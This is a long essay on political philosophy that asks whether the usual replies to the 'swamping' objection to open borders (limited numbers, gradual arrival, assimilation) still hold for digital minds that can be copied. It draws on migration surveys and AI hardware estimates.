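# Open borders and digital minds that can be copied: do the replies to the swamping objection still hold?

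## The case for open borders and the prospect of digital newcomers

Open borders is the position that states should let people enter and settle with few or no limits on number. No major country has open borders today, though the United States came close until the 1920s. Few people want them. *A Radical Case for Open Borders* (Caplan and Naik, 2014) cites a survey of forty-eight nations, in most of which under a tenth of respondents said "Let anyone come". But the position has serious defenders among philosophers and economists.

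An old objection to open borders, the swamping objection, is that newcomers would arrive in such numbers, or so fast, that the people already there (the incumbents) would lose something they may rightly protect. Defenders commonly reply that the number who come will be limited, that they will come gradually, and that they will assimilate. Some writers now expect newcomers of another kind, minds that run on computers and that anyone with the file and the hardware could copy. The three replies are based on experience with human migrants and may not hold for these minds.

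### A presumption that opponents must defeat

The case for open borders usually begins with the fact that keeping people out takes force. *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), a famous article by the political theorist Joseph Carens, opens with the line "Borders have guards and the guards have guns." Carens grants that guards may perhaps be justified in using force against criminals, subversives and armed invaders. But most of those trying to get in are peaceful people who want decent and secure lives, and he asks what gives anyone the right to point guns at them.

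The philosopher Michael Huemer turned that question into a short argument in *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), and later set it out in three steps in *The Right to Move versus the Right to Exclude*. He argues that people have a prima facie right to be free from harmful coercion, that immigration restrictions are harmful and coercive, and that people therefore have a prima facie right to be free from these restrictions.

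A prima facie right is one that holds unless special circumstances override it. Killing a person normally violates that person's rights, but killing in self-defence does not. Huemer illustrates the right against harmful coercion with a hungry man, Marvin, who sets out for a market where traders are willing to sell him bread. Another man, Sam, stops him by force, and Marvin goes home and starves. Huemer expects nearly everyone to judge that Sam has seriously wronged Marvin. He argues that a government that turns back would-be migrants treats them as Sam treats Marvin.

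Huemer rejects the objection that a government which refuses entry only declines to help. Sam did not cause Marvin's hunger either, he notes, yet became responsible for the result when he blocked the remedy. Most of what the migrant loses would also have come from private employers, landlords and shopkeepers who were willing to deal with him, so a government that keeps him out does more than withhold its own money. Some critics say instead that citizens may choose their fellow members, as a club does. Huemer replies that a citizen's right to avoid newcomers does not include a right to stop his neighbour from hiring them.

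This leaves room for justified exclusion, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude. For Huemer, a justified violation of a right must at least do much more good than harm. Defending the innocent can meet that standard, and perhaps so can preventing a far larger harm. Wanting to avoid competition for jobs or disliking peaceful cultural change cannot justify exclusion, because neither would have excused Sam. The method depends on readers accepting that a state is enough like Sam for the same verdict to apply, and people who think that political communities have special rights will dispute this.

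Carens instead starts from theories that many of his readers already hold and argues that each leads to open borders. Robert Nozick thought that the state may do no more than protect individual rights. Carens infers that such a state could not stop an American farmer from hiring willing Mexican workers. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own place in society. Carens extends the veil so that they do not know their country of birth either. They would then judge border rules from the position of the person who stood to lose most, the foreigner who wants to come in. They would protect the freedom to migrate for the same reason they protect religious freedom, which is that it might prove essential to their plans. Carens also argues from utilitarian premises.

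He grants an exception called the public-order proviso. If unrestricted entry would cause public order to break down, everyone's liberties would suffer, and even would-be migrants behind the veil of ignorance would accept limits. Anyone who invokes the proviso needs a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of that damage, not just a hypothetical threat.

The economist Bryan Caplan and his co-author Vipul Naik base their case on the size of the gains. Workers produce far more in rich countries than in poor ones, and Caplan and Naik calculate that an unskilled worker who moves from Nigeria to the United States earns over 1,000 per cent more. They cite a research review estimating that unrestricted migration would raise world output by 67 to 147 per cent. In their view, utilitarians, egalitarians, libertarians and Christians all have reason to want open borders, and even someone who cares only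 about current citizens could support them if the gains were taxed and the proceeds given to natives. They admit that forecasts of the gains need wide margins of error, because no major country has come close to open borders for almost a century. Huemer, who also mentions an estimated doubling of world output, cautions in a note that such estimates depend on "unrealistically enormous numbers of workers migrating".

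A better forecast could overturn Caplan and Naik's presumption. Huemer's is harder to shift because it concerns what a government owes to each person, and his premises don't depend on how many people migrate. Marvin has the same claim whether he comes alone or with ten million others. The number of migrants can matter only if it provides a reason strong enough to defeat the presumption. Defenders of open borders usually answer the swamping objection by arguing that so many people won't come, or that they won't do enough harm to defeat it.

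### Minds that can be copied

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that it has moral status, meaning that its interests count in their own right. One kind is the brain emulation, a simulation of a particular person's brain made from a scan. Holden Karnofsky calls such beings digital people, and his *Digital People FAQ* describes how a digital person might answer email, take video calls and work for an ordinary company from a virtual office. He adds that other digital minds might not derive from human brains or even much resemble them. Nobody could make a digital person when he wrote, and he thought neuroscience was nowhere near the knowledge that brain emulation requires. But he suspected that advanced AI might speed up research enough to produce digital people within a few decades.

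A template is a digital mind stored as a file, from which copies are made. It does nothing until somebody runs it, and each running copy is called an instance. Compute is the available hardware and running time. It limits how many instances can exist at once, because each needs its own share for as long as it runs.

To make another instance, an operator loads the template from storage onto free hardware and starts it. The new instance is an adult from the start, with no need for childhood or schooling. If the template speaks Portuguese and knows tax law, so does the instance. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, contrast this with human reproduction, "where it takes nine months to produce a drooling baby". The operator makes the thousandth copy the same way as the first, and can immediately replace a deleted instance with one of the newest edition. Two instances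 of the same template begin alike and diverge as their experiences differ.

As long as an instance earns enough to pay for its hardware, someone has a reason to build more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the original person running a second time. The word "instance" is neutral on this question, since two running copies are two instances on either view.

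People disagree about whether any existing AI system is conscious. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI of the right design could be conscious, and allow that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent". They also note that some theories of moral status do not require consciousness. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says there is so far "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, transcript published by Digital Watch, 2026).

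The best-known argument that brain emulations could be conscious is about gradual replacement, and Karnofsky gives a version of it. Suppose that someone replaces the neurons in his brain, one by one, with electronic devices that send exactly the same signals. His behaviour never changes, even once every neuron is a device. He could not have noticed his experience fading along the way, because noticing it might have led him to remark on it, which would have changed his behaviour. Karnofsky infers that consciousness depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material. A sceptic can reply that experience might fade without the person being able to notice or report it, a possibility the argument rules out by treating noticing as something that shows in behaviour. Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only close copies of human brains, so it lends little support to claims about today's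 chatbots, which nobody built by reproducing a brain neuron by neuron.

The question about open borders therefore assumes that some digital minds have moral status. If none do, Huemer's argument does not apply, because limiting their number would harm none of them, and a society could ration them like any other machine.

### Where the comparison with immigration comes from

Shulman and Bostrom reach the comparison by considering how to share resources with digital minds. Suppose that these minds exist in great numbers and can each live well on much less than a human needs. A government that gave everyone an equal basic income would soon run out of money, or would have to cut the payment below what keeps a human alive. It could avoid this by favouring humans. One possible justification they consider is that communities may put their own members ahead of outsiders whose need and moral status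 are just as great. They observe that states are already generally more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners, including foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more.

Shulman and Bostrom are wary of this answer because people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing many human groups. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They also doubt that the answer would draw the line where its defenders want it. If closeness to the community is what counts, a digital mind that works as an adviser or personal assistant may have a better claim than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

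Their parallel concerns who gets aid, which is a narrower question than who may enter. Huemer accepts that a state may have to spend more on its own citizens than on foreigners, but he denies that this entitles it to coerce foreigners for its citizens' benefit. A defender of open borders could likewise argue that incumbents might owe digital minds less support but still have no right to shut them out.

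Harari brought the comparison to a much larger audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He told leaders that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis of "millions of AIs", as The Christian Post reported in *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026). They would travel at the speed of light and need no visas. Some would be useful, as doctors, teachers and even border guards. People who worry about human immigrants say that they take jobs, change the culture and may be disloyal. Harari doubted that this was true of all human immigrants but said it would definitely be true of "AI immigrants". He expected them to be loyal to a company or government abroad, most probably in China or the United States, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had used the same phrase earlier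 that month for robots that would do work people no longer want to do, as El HuffPost recounted in *Noah Harari hiela Davos con su reflexión más provocadora* (2026).

Harari was talking about what AIs would do to the countries that receive them. He said that AIs have no mind and are obviously not persons, and he asked his audience whether the law should treat them as persons anyway, as it treats companies, with rights to own property and to sue. Someone who agrees with him can fear the newcomers without owing them anything. But if digital minds have moral status, existing residents' fears have to be weighed against claims that the newcomers hold in their own right.

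The comparison also breaks down because a migrant exists before anyone decides whether to admit her, whereas a copy does not exist until someone makes it. Huemer calls coercion harmful when force leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Sam does this to Marvin, who is already hungry when Sam stops him. If a law forbids an operator to start one more instance, the template stays on the disk and no one is left hungry. Huemer's second premise, that the restriction harms those it keeps out, then applies to nobody, unless a copy counts as more life for a person who already exists or someone can be wronged by never being made.

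Shulman and Bostrom therefore separate the question of whether to create new digital minds from the question of how to live alongside existing ones. An instance that is already running in one country and wants to work in another is in much the same position as Marvin, and the presumption against excluding it is as strong as its moral status allows. A digital mind that wants to copy itself is a harder case, because it already exists and a ban on copying would restrict it regardless of what is owed to the copy. Shulman and Bostrom note that applying such a ban to humans would infringe their liberty to reproduce.

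## What the swamping objection claims

Someone can welcome immigrants and still reject open borders. The economist Tyler Cowen wants the United States to admit many more people, skilled and unskilled, yet thinks the idea of fully open borders "should scare people". Vipul Naik quotes and answers him in *What I would like from Tyler Cowen*, a post on Open Borders, a website run by advocates of the policy. Cowen worries about how many people would come if nothing limited their number. The swamping objection is about this number, so those who make it can grant that every newcomer is peaceful and hard-working.

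### The word and the argument

Many people find the word "swamping" demeaning. Margaret Thatcher said in 1978 that people feared Britain might be "rather swamped". The Conversation lists her remark among the fluid metaphors that British politicians have used to link immigration to disaster. When the home secretary David Blunkett used the word in 2002, The Independent's *We should fight to defeat the racists in our midst* said he should have known better. In 2014 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, spoke of whole towns "swamped by huge numbers of migrant workers", and the Labour MP Keith Vaz called his comments "nasty, inappropriate and wrong", as Channel 4 News reported. Clayton (2022), in *‘Swamping’, ‘Cockroaches’, ‘Invasion’*, counts "swamping" among the dehumanising metaphors for migrants. The word likens migrants to a flood, which leaves out that they are individuals with reasons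 for coming.

But people who use the word sometimes have a definite claim in mind. Blunkett later said he had been describing the anxiety of hard-pressed northern communities that were about to receive many asylum seekers when doctors' surgeries, schools and social housing were already under strain (quoted in LabourList, *David Blunkett backs Fallon’s “swamped” comments*, 2014). Defenders of open borders use the word too. The website Open Borders has a page called "Swamped", which calls the worry serious and important but adds that it hardly applies to moderate increases in immigration.

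We can state the argument without the metaphor:

1. The arrival premise: without limits on entry, newcomers will arrive in some number N and at some rate R.
2. The loss premise: at that N or that R, incumbents will lose some good G.
3. The protection premise: incumbents may protect G by keeping newcomers out.
4. The conclusion: a state may therefore limit entry.

The arrival and loss premises are predictions, and the protection premise is a moral claim. Even if all three are true, they justify only the limits needed to stop the loss, so Cowen can accept the argument and still want far more immigration than the United States allows.

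Some people who defend a right to immigrate accept a version of the swamping objection. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought that a state should let people in unless it has specific grounds for refusing, but he recognised two such grounds: overcrowding, and the risk that immigrants from a different culture would "submerge" the existing population. The political theorist David Miller reports Dummett's view in *Is there a human right to immigrate?* (2015), but denies that there is any such human right. He gives three reasons why a state might want to control entry: the size of its population, its culture, and the make-up of its citizen body.

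How serious the loss must be to justify exclusion depends on whether exclusion is presumed to violate a right. Huemer presumes that it does, so for him exclusion must prevent far more harm than it causes. Miller thinks that exclusion usually violates no human right, so a legitimate interest in controlling numbers may be enough. The two could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether exclusion is justified.

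### Four goods that incumbents might lose

Objectors want to protect at least four different goods: public services and wages, working institutions, a shared culture, and control of elections. The harm may come from the total number of newcomers, their share of the population, or how fast they arrive, so slowing the inflow helps only where speed is the problem.

For public services, the problem is mostly how fast people arrive, because a town needs years to build schools and train doctors. The total number matters more where supply cannot grow, as with land. Miller notes that governments plan employment, house-building and health services around an expected population, and may one day do the same for greenhouse gas emissions. He thinks a state has an interest in being able to raise or lower its population as its other policies require. He does not claim that every country has a maximum population,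 since states have often wanted more people.

Speed also seems to matter most for wages. Caplan and Naik cite the case of Israel, which had 4.6 million people in 1989 and took in 700,000 immigrants from the Soviet Union between 1990 and 1997, about half of them within two years. Native wages seem to have fallen by about 5 per cent at first, but by 1997 they were back to the level economists would have expected without the immigration. The immigrants had stayed, so their total number cannot explain the dip. Caplan and Naik attribute the recovery to investment catching up with the larger workforce. They acknowledge that Israel is a single, unusual case, but they also cite a survey of research in which a rise of ten percentage points in the immigrant share of the workforce lowers native wages by only 1 per cent.

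Immigration's effect on public budgets depends on who comes as well as how many. Caplan and Naik cite an estimate that a highly educated immigrant to the United States brings a net fiscal gain of $96,000, while an uneducated one brings a net cost of $36,000. They see no solid reason to expect the average immigrant to be a fiscal drain, but they concede that open borders would multiply the average effect, whatever it turned out to be.

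Cowen worries mainly about institutions. He argues that American institutions, infrastructure and welfare policies now suit a country with higher average incomes than the United States would have under free immigration, which was not the case in 1910. He thinks adding 500 million or a billion poor people would probably "destroy the goose laying the golden eggs". He also asks how open borders would work in Iceland, Switzerland or Taiwan. This question concerns immigrants' share of the population, because an inflow that is tiny relative to a large country's population could outnumber the population of a small one. In another piece he estimates that the United States could remain a "high-quality capitalist democracy" only if the share of people living in shantytowns stayed somewhere below 15 per cent.

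Naik replies that free movement within Europe's Schengen area, which includes Switzerland, has produced significant migration but no catastrophe. He also asks over what period Cowen's 500 million would arrive. Nathan Smith, an economist who also writes for Open Borders, asks what would go wrong if 20 per cent of Americans lived in shantytowns. Those residents might vote for heavy redistribution, but only if the state let them.

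These are fair questions, and Cowen's figure of 15 per cent looks more like a hunch than a finding. But much of his point has been conceded by one contributor to Open Borders, who was fairly confident that the American political system could absorb 150 to 200 million immigrants over a couple of decades and keep its basic character, but does not think it could absorb a billion, even over fifty years. A billion people over fifty years would be at least five times as many, arriving two or three times as fast, so spreading out the inflow does not remove the worry.

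Miller's argument about culture requires only some convergence in language, political values and everyday behaviour, which helps people trust one another and feel at home. This convergence takes time and money, and is easier when immigration is steady and fairly low, because the state can then provide language classes and other help. He answers the objection that cultures are always changing by saying that people may reasonably care whether change comes from within or from outside forces they cannot control. If newcomers would have integrated given more time, the harm comes from the speed of immigration. Dummett's fear that immigrants will submerge a culture is about their share of the population, since a small minority could hardly submerge a culture however suddenly it arrived.

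A critic of open borders, writing for the Hoover Institution with help from an anonymous philosopher, adds that diversity lowers trust. The critic cites Robert Putnam's research and notes that trust in the United States has fallen almost continuously since 1965, when mass non-Western immigration began. Much else changed in those decades, and the critic accepts that the rise of cable news and social media is probably part of the cause. The critic also grants that the effect varies with how far immigrants integrate, which makes it weaker evidence for a limit based only on numbers.

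For control of elections, the relevant share is the newcomers' share of voters, and its effect depends on how differently they vote from incumbents. If incumbents favour a policy by 52 to 48 and newcomers oppose it by 70 to 30, the result flips once newcomers make up about 9 per cent of voters. If incumbents favour the policy by 60 to 40, newcomers must make up a third of voters to flip it. If newcomers split exactly as incumbents do, no number of them changes the result. This fits Miller's remark that the composition of the citizen body matters most where rival ethnic or religious groups are evenly balanced.

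Miller argues that a democratic people is entitled to make decisions that will last for decades, and so may also resist changes in its membership that would reverse them, provided it respects the basic rights of those affected. The Hoover critic compares unwanted immigration to an unauthorised issue of voting shares, which can take control of a company away from its shareholders. The critic also imagines that Russia, instead of invading Ukraine, had first filled it with Russian settlers and then held a vote on joining Russia. Nearly everyone would think this wrong, but they may object because a hostile government planned the annexation. Ordinary migrants come for their own reasons, so the critic needs a further argument to show that they do the same wrong if their combined votes have a similar effect without any plan.

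Supporters of open borders have also worried about this. A post on Open Borders (2013) asked whether democracy, in the sense of one person, one vote, would be viable under open borders.

### The objection restated for digital minds

For digital minds, the arrival premise covers instances that come from abroad and those that someone starts inside the country. Because copying is quick, both N and R could be very large.

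Shulman and Bostrom's basic-income case shows how the loss premise would work for public services. They give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a country of 10 million humans divides $200 billion a year equally among its residents. Each person gets $20,000, and a human needs $10,000 to live. Instances then begin to claim equal shares. When there are 10 million of them, the payment is $10,000, and one more claimant pushes it below what a human needs. A population that starts at 10,000 instances passes that point at its tenth doubling. After ten more doublings, there are over 10 billion instances, and everyone receives about $19 a year.

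If a fund of F is split equally among H humans and D digital claimants, each receives F/(H + D). This payment falls below c, the amount a human needs to live, once D exceeds F/c − H.

The fund might grow, because instances can work and pay tax. If each one adds an amount t, the payment becomes (F + tD)/(H + D), which approaches t as D increases. However large the original fund, humans are safe in the long run only if each extra instance brings in at least as much revenue as a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to doubt that income tax could raise this much. If people keep making digital minds until another one no longer pays for itself, competition could push wages down towards what it costs to run a machine. Taxes on land or on the owners of the hardware might raise much more, since Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth. The outcome therefore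 depends heavily on who owns that wealth and whether the state can tax it.

Human migrants could strain a basic income too, but they need roughly as much to live on as the incumbents do. As the payment fell towards that level, they would have less reason to move to collect it. Instances can live on far less, so there would still be a reason to make more of them after the payment had become useless to humans. Shulman and Bostrom add that dividing the money by how much each recipient would benefit, instead of equally, would not help humans either, because the same money might buy a day of life for a human or a year for a digital mind.

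Israel's recovery may not be a good guide to wages when the workers are digital. In Israel, new investment gave the larger workforce more to work with. Investment in computer hardware can also make room for more digital workers, so capital and labour may grow together and wages may stay low.

Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss institutions or culture in these terms, so we have to reason by analogy. Cowen's worry about average income would apply even to highly skilled instances if most of them earned little more than their running costs. Institutions are also built on the assumption that most of this year's residents will still be there next year. That would no longer be true if operators routinely deleted older instances and replaced them with newer ones.

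A digital mind might know the local language perfectly and still change the culture through how much of the conversation it takes up. According to Digital Watch's transcript of his Davos talk, Harari worries about children who may interact mostly with AIs from the day they are born. This could happen even if no AI were a resident or a voter.

Electoral swamping could cause the other losses too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds formed an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control of transfer payments and property rights. Humans could then lose the power to protect their basic income. The Ukraine example also becomes more relevant, because one operator with enough hardware could deliberately create a bloc of voters.

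### Where each reply meets the argument

Two of the replies deny the arrival premise, at least in the form that the objector needs. One says that only so many will come, so N will be too small to do the harm. The other says that they will come gradually, so R will be too low. Both replies are forecasts, and Miller answers them. He grants that a right to immigrate would burden states little if few people wanted to move, or if as many left each country as entered it. But he thinks that anyone who claims such a right must be able to defend it in unfavourable conditions too, and that much of the world is in those conditions now.

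People who reply that newcomers will assimilate reject the loss premise. They accept that many may come but expect them to take on the language, norms and political habits of the society they join, so that its culture and elections will be safe. This reply does little to address the strain on public services, since an assimilated family needs as much housing as any other. Slower arrival helps more with services than with culture or elections. It gives builders and employers time to adjust, but a slow inflow that lasts long enough can still make newcomers a majority.

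Other replies deny or qualify the protection premise. Caplan and Naik argue that even if open borders did threaten some good, a state could protect it with a "keyhole solution", a measure narrower than exclusion, such as charging newcomers extra taxes, restricting their benefits or withholding the vote. Caplan also denies that the good at stake always favours exclusion. People often ask him how he can support open borders when he believes that voters irrationally oppose free markets, and that voters from less market-friendly countries are probably worse. In a post on Econlib (2010), he answers that open borders are a very important part of the free market, since labour makes up roughly 70 per cent of the economy. Carens's public-order proviso qualifies the premise by allowing exclusion only to prevent a breakdown of order.

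To test whether a reply carries over to digital minds, we can ask which fact about human migrants it relies on and whether that fact is also true of copies. The Israeli evidence is reassuring about human workers because extra investment raises their wages without creating more of them. With digital workers, investment may also create more of them, so the same reassurance would need support from another fact, such as a lasting shortage of compute. A reply that fails this test may still hold for human migrants. Its failure also wouldn't prove the protection premise, because incumbents who stand to lose something must still show that they may keep others out to protect it.

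## The reply that only so many will come

Most people do not want to emigrate. Defenders of open borders can therefore grant that some number of newcomers would be too many, but argue that fewer than that would come. The best evidence comes from the polling company Gallup, which has asked adults around the world whether they want to emigrate almost every year since 2007.

### How many people would move

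Between 2007 and 2009, Gallup interviewed 259,542 people aged 15 and over, by telephone or face to face, in 135 countries with 93 per cent of the world's adults. It asked whether, "Ideally, if you had the opportunity", they would move permanently to another country or stay in their own. About 16 per cent said they would like to move, which Esipova and Ray, in *700 Million Worldwide Desire to Migrate Permanently*, project to roughly 700 million people. Open Borders cites a follow-up that put the figure at 630 million by 2010. In 2025 Gallup interviewed over 144,000 adults in 140 countries, and Ray and Pugliese, in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low*, report a share of 15 per cent, or an estimated 900 million. The share has hardly changed since 2009, but the number is higher because Gallup is projecting from a larger adult population.

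So about 85 per cent of adults would rather stay where they are, even when the question mentions none of the drawbacks of moving. Far fewer people plan to move than would like to. Open Borders lists another Gallup report from those years, headlined "Nearly 50 Million Worldwide Planning to Migrate Soon", and 50 million is about one in fourteen of the 700 million who would like to move. Esipova and Ray describe their findings as aspirations, not intentions.

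The gap between wishing and planning to move is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gallup's respondents made their plans under existing restrictions. Someone with no chance of a visa has little reason to save for the journey, so open borders would turn some wishes into plans. The pool of potential migrants might also be larger than 900 million. Open Borders cites a Gallup survey from 2009 and 2010 in which about 1.1 billion people said they would move for temporary work, and some of them might stay.

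Would-be migrants want to go to different places, though. In the first survey, 24 per cent of them, or more than 165 million adults, chose the United States. By 2025 the share had fallen to 15 per cent, or about 134 million.

Bryan Caplan adds that migration discourages further migration. The economist David Henderson had suggested, as an upper estimate, that 300 million people might move to the United States within a couple of years of its opening the border. Caplan thought this too high, because rents would rise and wages for low-skilled work would fall as people arrived. He pointed out that every American is free to move to New York City and most choose not to. Henderson answered on Econlib in 2011 that Americans have long had that freedom, so the city's population has already adjusted to it, while the populations of countries with closed borders have not had the chance to adjust. Henderson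 is right that we can learn little from New York about what happens just after a border opens. But rising rents and falling wages would still discourage migration, and his figure is well above the number of adults who told Gallup they wanted to go to the United States.

### Countries that could still be overwhelmed

A limited number of migrants worldwide could still be a very large number for one country. Gallup's Potential Net Migration Index is the number of adults who would like to move to a country minus the number who would like to leave, as a percentage of the country's adult population. In the first surveys Singapore scored highest, at +260 per cent. If everyone had moved as they wished, its adult population would have risen from 3.6 million to as many as 13 million, while that of the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have fallen from 32 million to as few as 13 million. Caplan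 himself cited the Singapore figure in *How Singapore's #1*, on his blog Bet On It, along with a score of +60 per cent for the United States.

The latest scores come from over 430,000 interviews in 149 countries and areas between 2023 and 2025. Ray and Pugliese's *How Migration Could Reshape Populations and Labor Forces* reports scores of +225 per cent for Canada, +138 per cent for Ireland and +37 per cent for the United States. In Iceland and Switzerland, two of the countries Tyler Cowen asked about, the population aged 15 to 29 would grow at least sixfold.

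Canada's score of +225 per cent means that it would have 325 adults for every 100 it has now. At least 225 of them, or 69 per cent, would be newcomers. The same calculation gives at least 58 per cent for Ireland and 27 per cent for the United States. If newcomers could vote, they would be a majority in Canada and Ireland, and in the United States they could change the result of any close election in which they voted very differently from incumbents.

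Gallup stresses that the index does not predict migration. The index assumes that everyone moves to their first choice, whatever happens to rents and wages as people move, which probably overstates the numbers. But it also assumes that every country opens its borders at once. A country that opened alone might attract people whose first choice had stayed shut, so its score is not an upper limit on how many would come.

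The reply is therefore reasonably strong for the United States and weak for Canada, Ireland and Singapore. Defenders of open borders who want to reassure those countries need another argument, perhaps that most people who say they want to move would never do so.

### Why copies do not come from a limited pool

The reply depends on two facts about human beings. First, opening a border lets existing people move but does not create more of them, so every adult that Singapore gains is one that another country loses. Second, each potential migrant already has a life somewhere, usually with family, friends and a familiar language, and for most people this is reason enough to stay.

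Neither fact holds for copies. When an operator starts a million instances, no other country's population shrinks. The number of potential newcomers also depends on the policy. If a state announced it would admit any instance that applied, operators could respond by making more applicants.

A new instance also has no home to leave. A copy of a brain emulation might remember one and miss it, but the copy would begin existing wherever the operator chose to run it. Gallup's 15 per cent is an average over people who differ, whereas instances of one template start out alike. If the template is willing to live in a certain country, all million copies will be willing at first, and if it is unwilling, the operator can look for another template.

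Operators might also be able to design minds that are willing to migrate. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that somebody press a particular red button at least once. They are discussing how little such minds could need to live well, but a designer with that much control over a mind's preferences could also make it content to live anywhere.

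Instances already running abroad do exist before they apply, and they may have colleagues or friends where they are. A government could count them, but the count would soon be out of date because their operators could copy them before the border opened.

Caplan's point about rents and wages carries over in part. As operators start more instances, wages fall and the price of hardware rises. But whereas human migrants stop coming when the destination no longer looks better than home, operators will keep starting instances until another one would not earn its running costs, however low wages have fallen by then.

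### The limit set by hardware

Even so, the number of instances is not unbounded, since each needs its share of compute. Shulman and Bostrom expect exponential growth, or faster, only until other constraints stop it. If K is the amount of hardware available and k is the amount that each instance needs, the number that can run at once is

N = K/k.

This counts instances that run all the time at about human speed. An operator could fit more residents on the same hardware by running them in turns, and an instance that was paused for most of the year could still vote on election day. The operator could also run fewer instances at higher speed. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, given enough hardware, and that the hardware needed would at first rise roughly in proportion to the speed.

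For K we can use estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. It measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. This measure is an imperfect guide to real performance. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running yet. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were in operation, and if they take six months, about 12 million.

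The value of k is unknown because nobody knows how to build a digital mind. The table below therefore uses five values, and assumes that all 16 million H100-equivalents run only digital minds.

The table also needs figures for power and cost. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that just over 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 700 watts each. For cost, Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's hardware grew that year from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. If its average for the year was midway between those figures, it paid about $15,000 per H100-equivalent.

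| H100-equivalents per instance (k) | Instances at once | Power per instance | Yearly cost per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 billion | 7 watts | $150 |
| 0.1 | 160 million | 70 watts | $1,500 |
| 1 | 16 million | 700 watts | $15,000 |
| 10 | 1.6 million | 7 kilowatts | $150,000 |
| 100 | 160,000 | 70 kilowatts | $1.5 million |

If each instance needs a hundred H100-equivalents, the reply that only so many will come holds for now. The world could run only 160,000 instances, and hardly any would earn the $1.5 million a year that each one costs.

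If each instance needs one chip, the reply is weak. An instance that costs $15,000 a year would pay for itself in many ordinary office jobs in rich countries, so cost would not keep the number down. The chips of 2025 could run 16 million instances, which is tiny compared with a world population of about eight billion but more than the population of many countries. In the basic-income example, the payment fell below what a human needs once more than 10 million instances claimed it. A single company with OpenAI's hardware could run 1.7 million.

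For digital minds to outnumber all humans on the same chips, operators would have to fit 500 instances on each H100-equivalent. This may not be absurd, since several minds might share hardware. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives the example of one model, on one cluster of chips, that supplies the conversation of a hundred virtual friends. Whether those would be a hundred minds or one depends on how we count them, and how we count them also matters for voting.

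Power could become a tighter limit than chips as the number of instances grows. If each instance ran on one H100-equivalent, a billion would need about 700 gigawatts, some seventy times the 10 gigawatts that The Decoder gives for the existing chips. Running them would require new power stations as well as new chips.

### A ceiling that rises with demand

The table treats K and k as fixed, but both are changing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI hardware tripled in 2025. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. Chips were doing more of this work per basic operation. If digital minds benefited from similar improvements, k would fall and the same hardware would support more of them.

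Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, doubts that hardware will limit the number of digital minds. He expects there to be enough hardware for most purposes, so the number will depend mainly on demand. He thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though he says a 95 per cent confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude.

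Limited demand for digital minds is a weak substitute for the human reluctance to move. Shiller thinks the number of digital minds in social roles, such as virtual friends and personal secretaries, will be tied to the number of humans. But two companions per person would already make humans a minority, which would not reassure anyone worried about being outvoted. He sees no such tie for minds that replace office workers or take part in simulations, and these could be by far the most numerous if demand for them took off.

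Other evidence suggests that hardware is scarcer than Shiller expects. In a May 2026 newsletter, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI doubts that this spending can keep growing so fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

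Although a shortage of chips would slow the growth in the number of digital minds, it would not necessarily keep that number small. Digital minds would have to compete for chips with chatbots, recommendation systems and other software, but the instances that earned the most could outbid many other uses. Digital workers might also produce the economic growth that Epoch AI describes, and so help pay for more hardware.

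### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. They told participants to consider only those with a capacity for welfare (how well or badly life can go for them) at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median forecast was a 20 per cent chance that someone would create such a mind by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2050.

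For one question, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created no later than 2040. They estimated how many years it would take for the "collective welfare capacity of all digital minds together" to match that of at least a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. The median answer for a billion was within five years.

The forecast is of total capacity for welfare, not the number of minds, so a mind with ten times a human's capacity would count as ten humans. Most participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first decade. If we leave those out, matching a billion humans would take between a million and about a billion minds. Running a billion minds on the chips that existed in 2025 would put more than sixty on each H100-equivalent, so a number near the top of that range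 would require far more hardware or minds that need very little compute.

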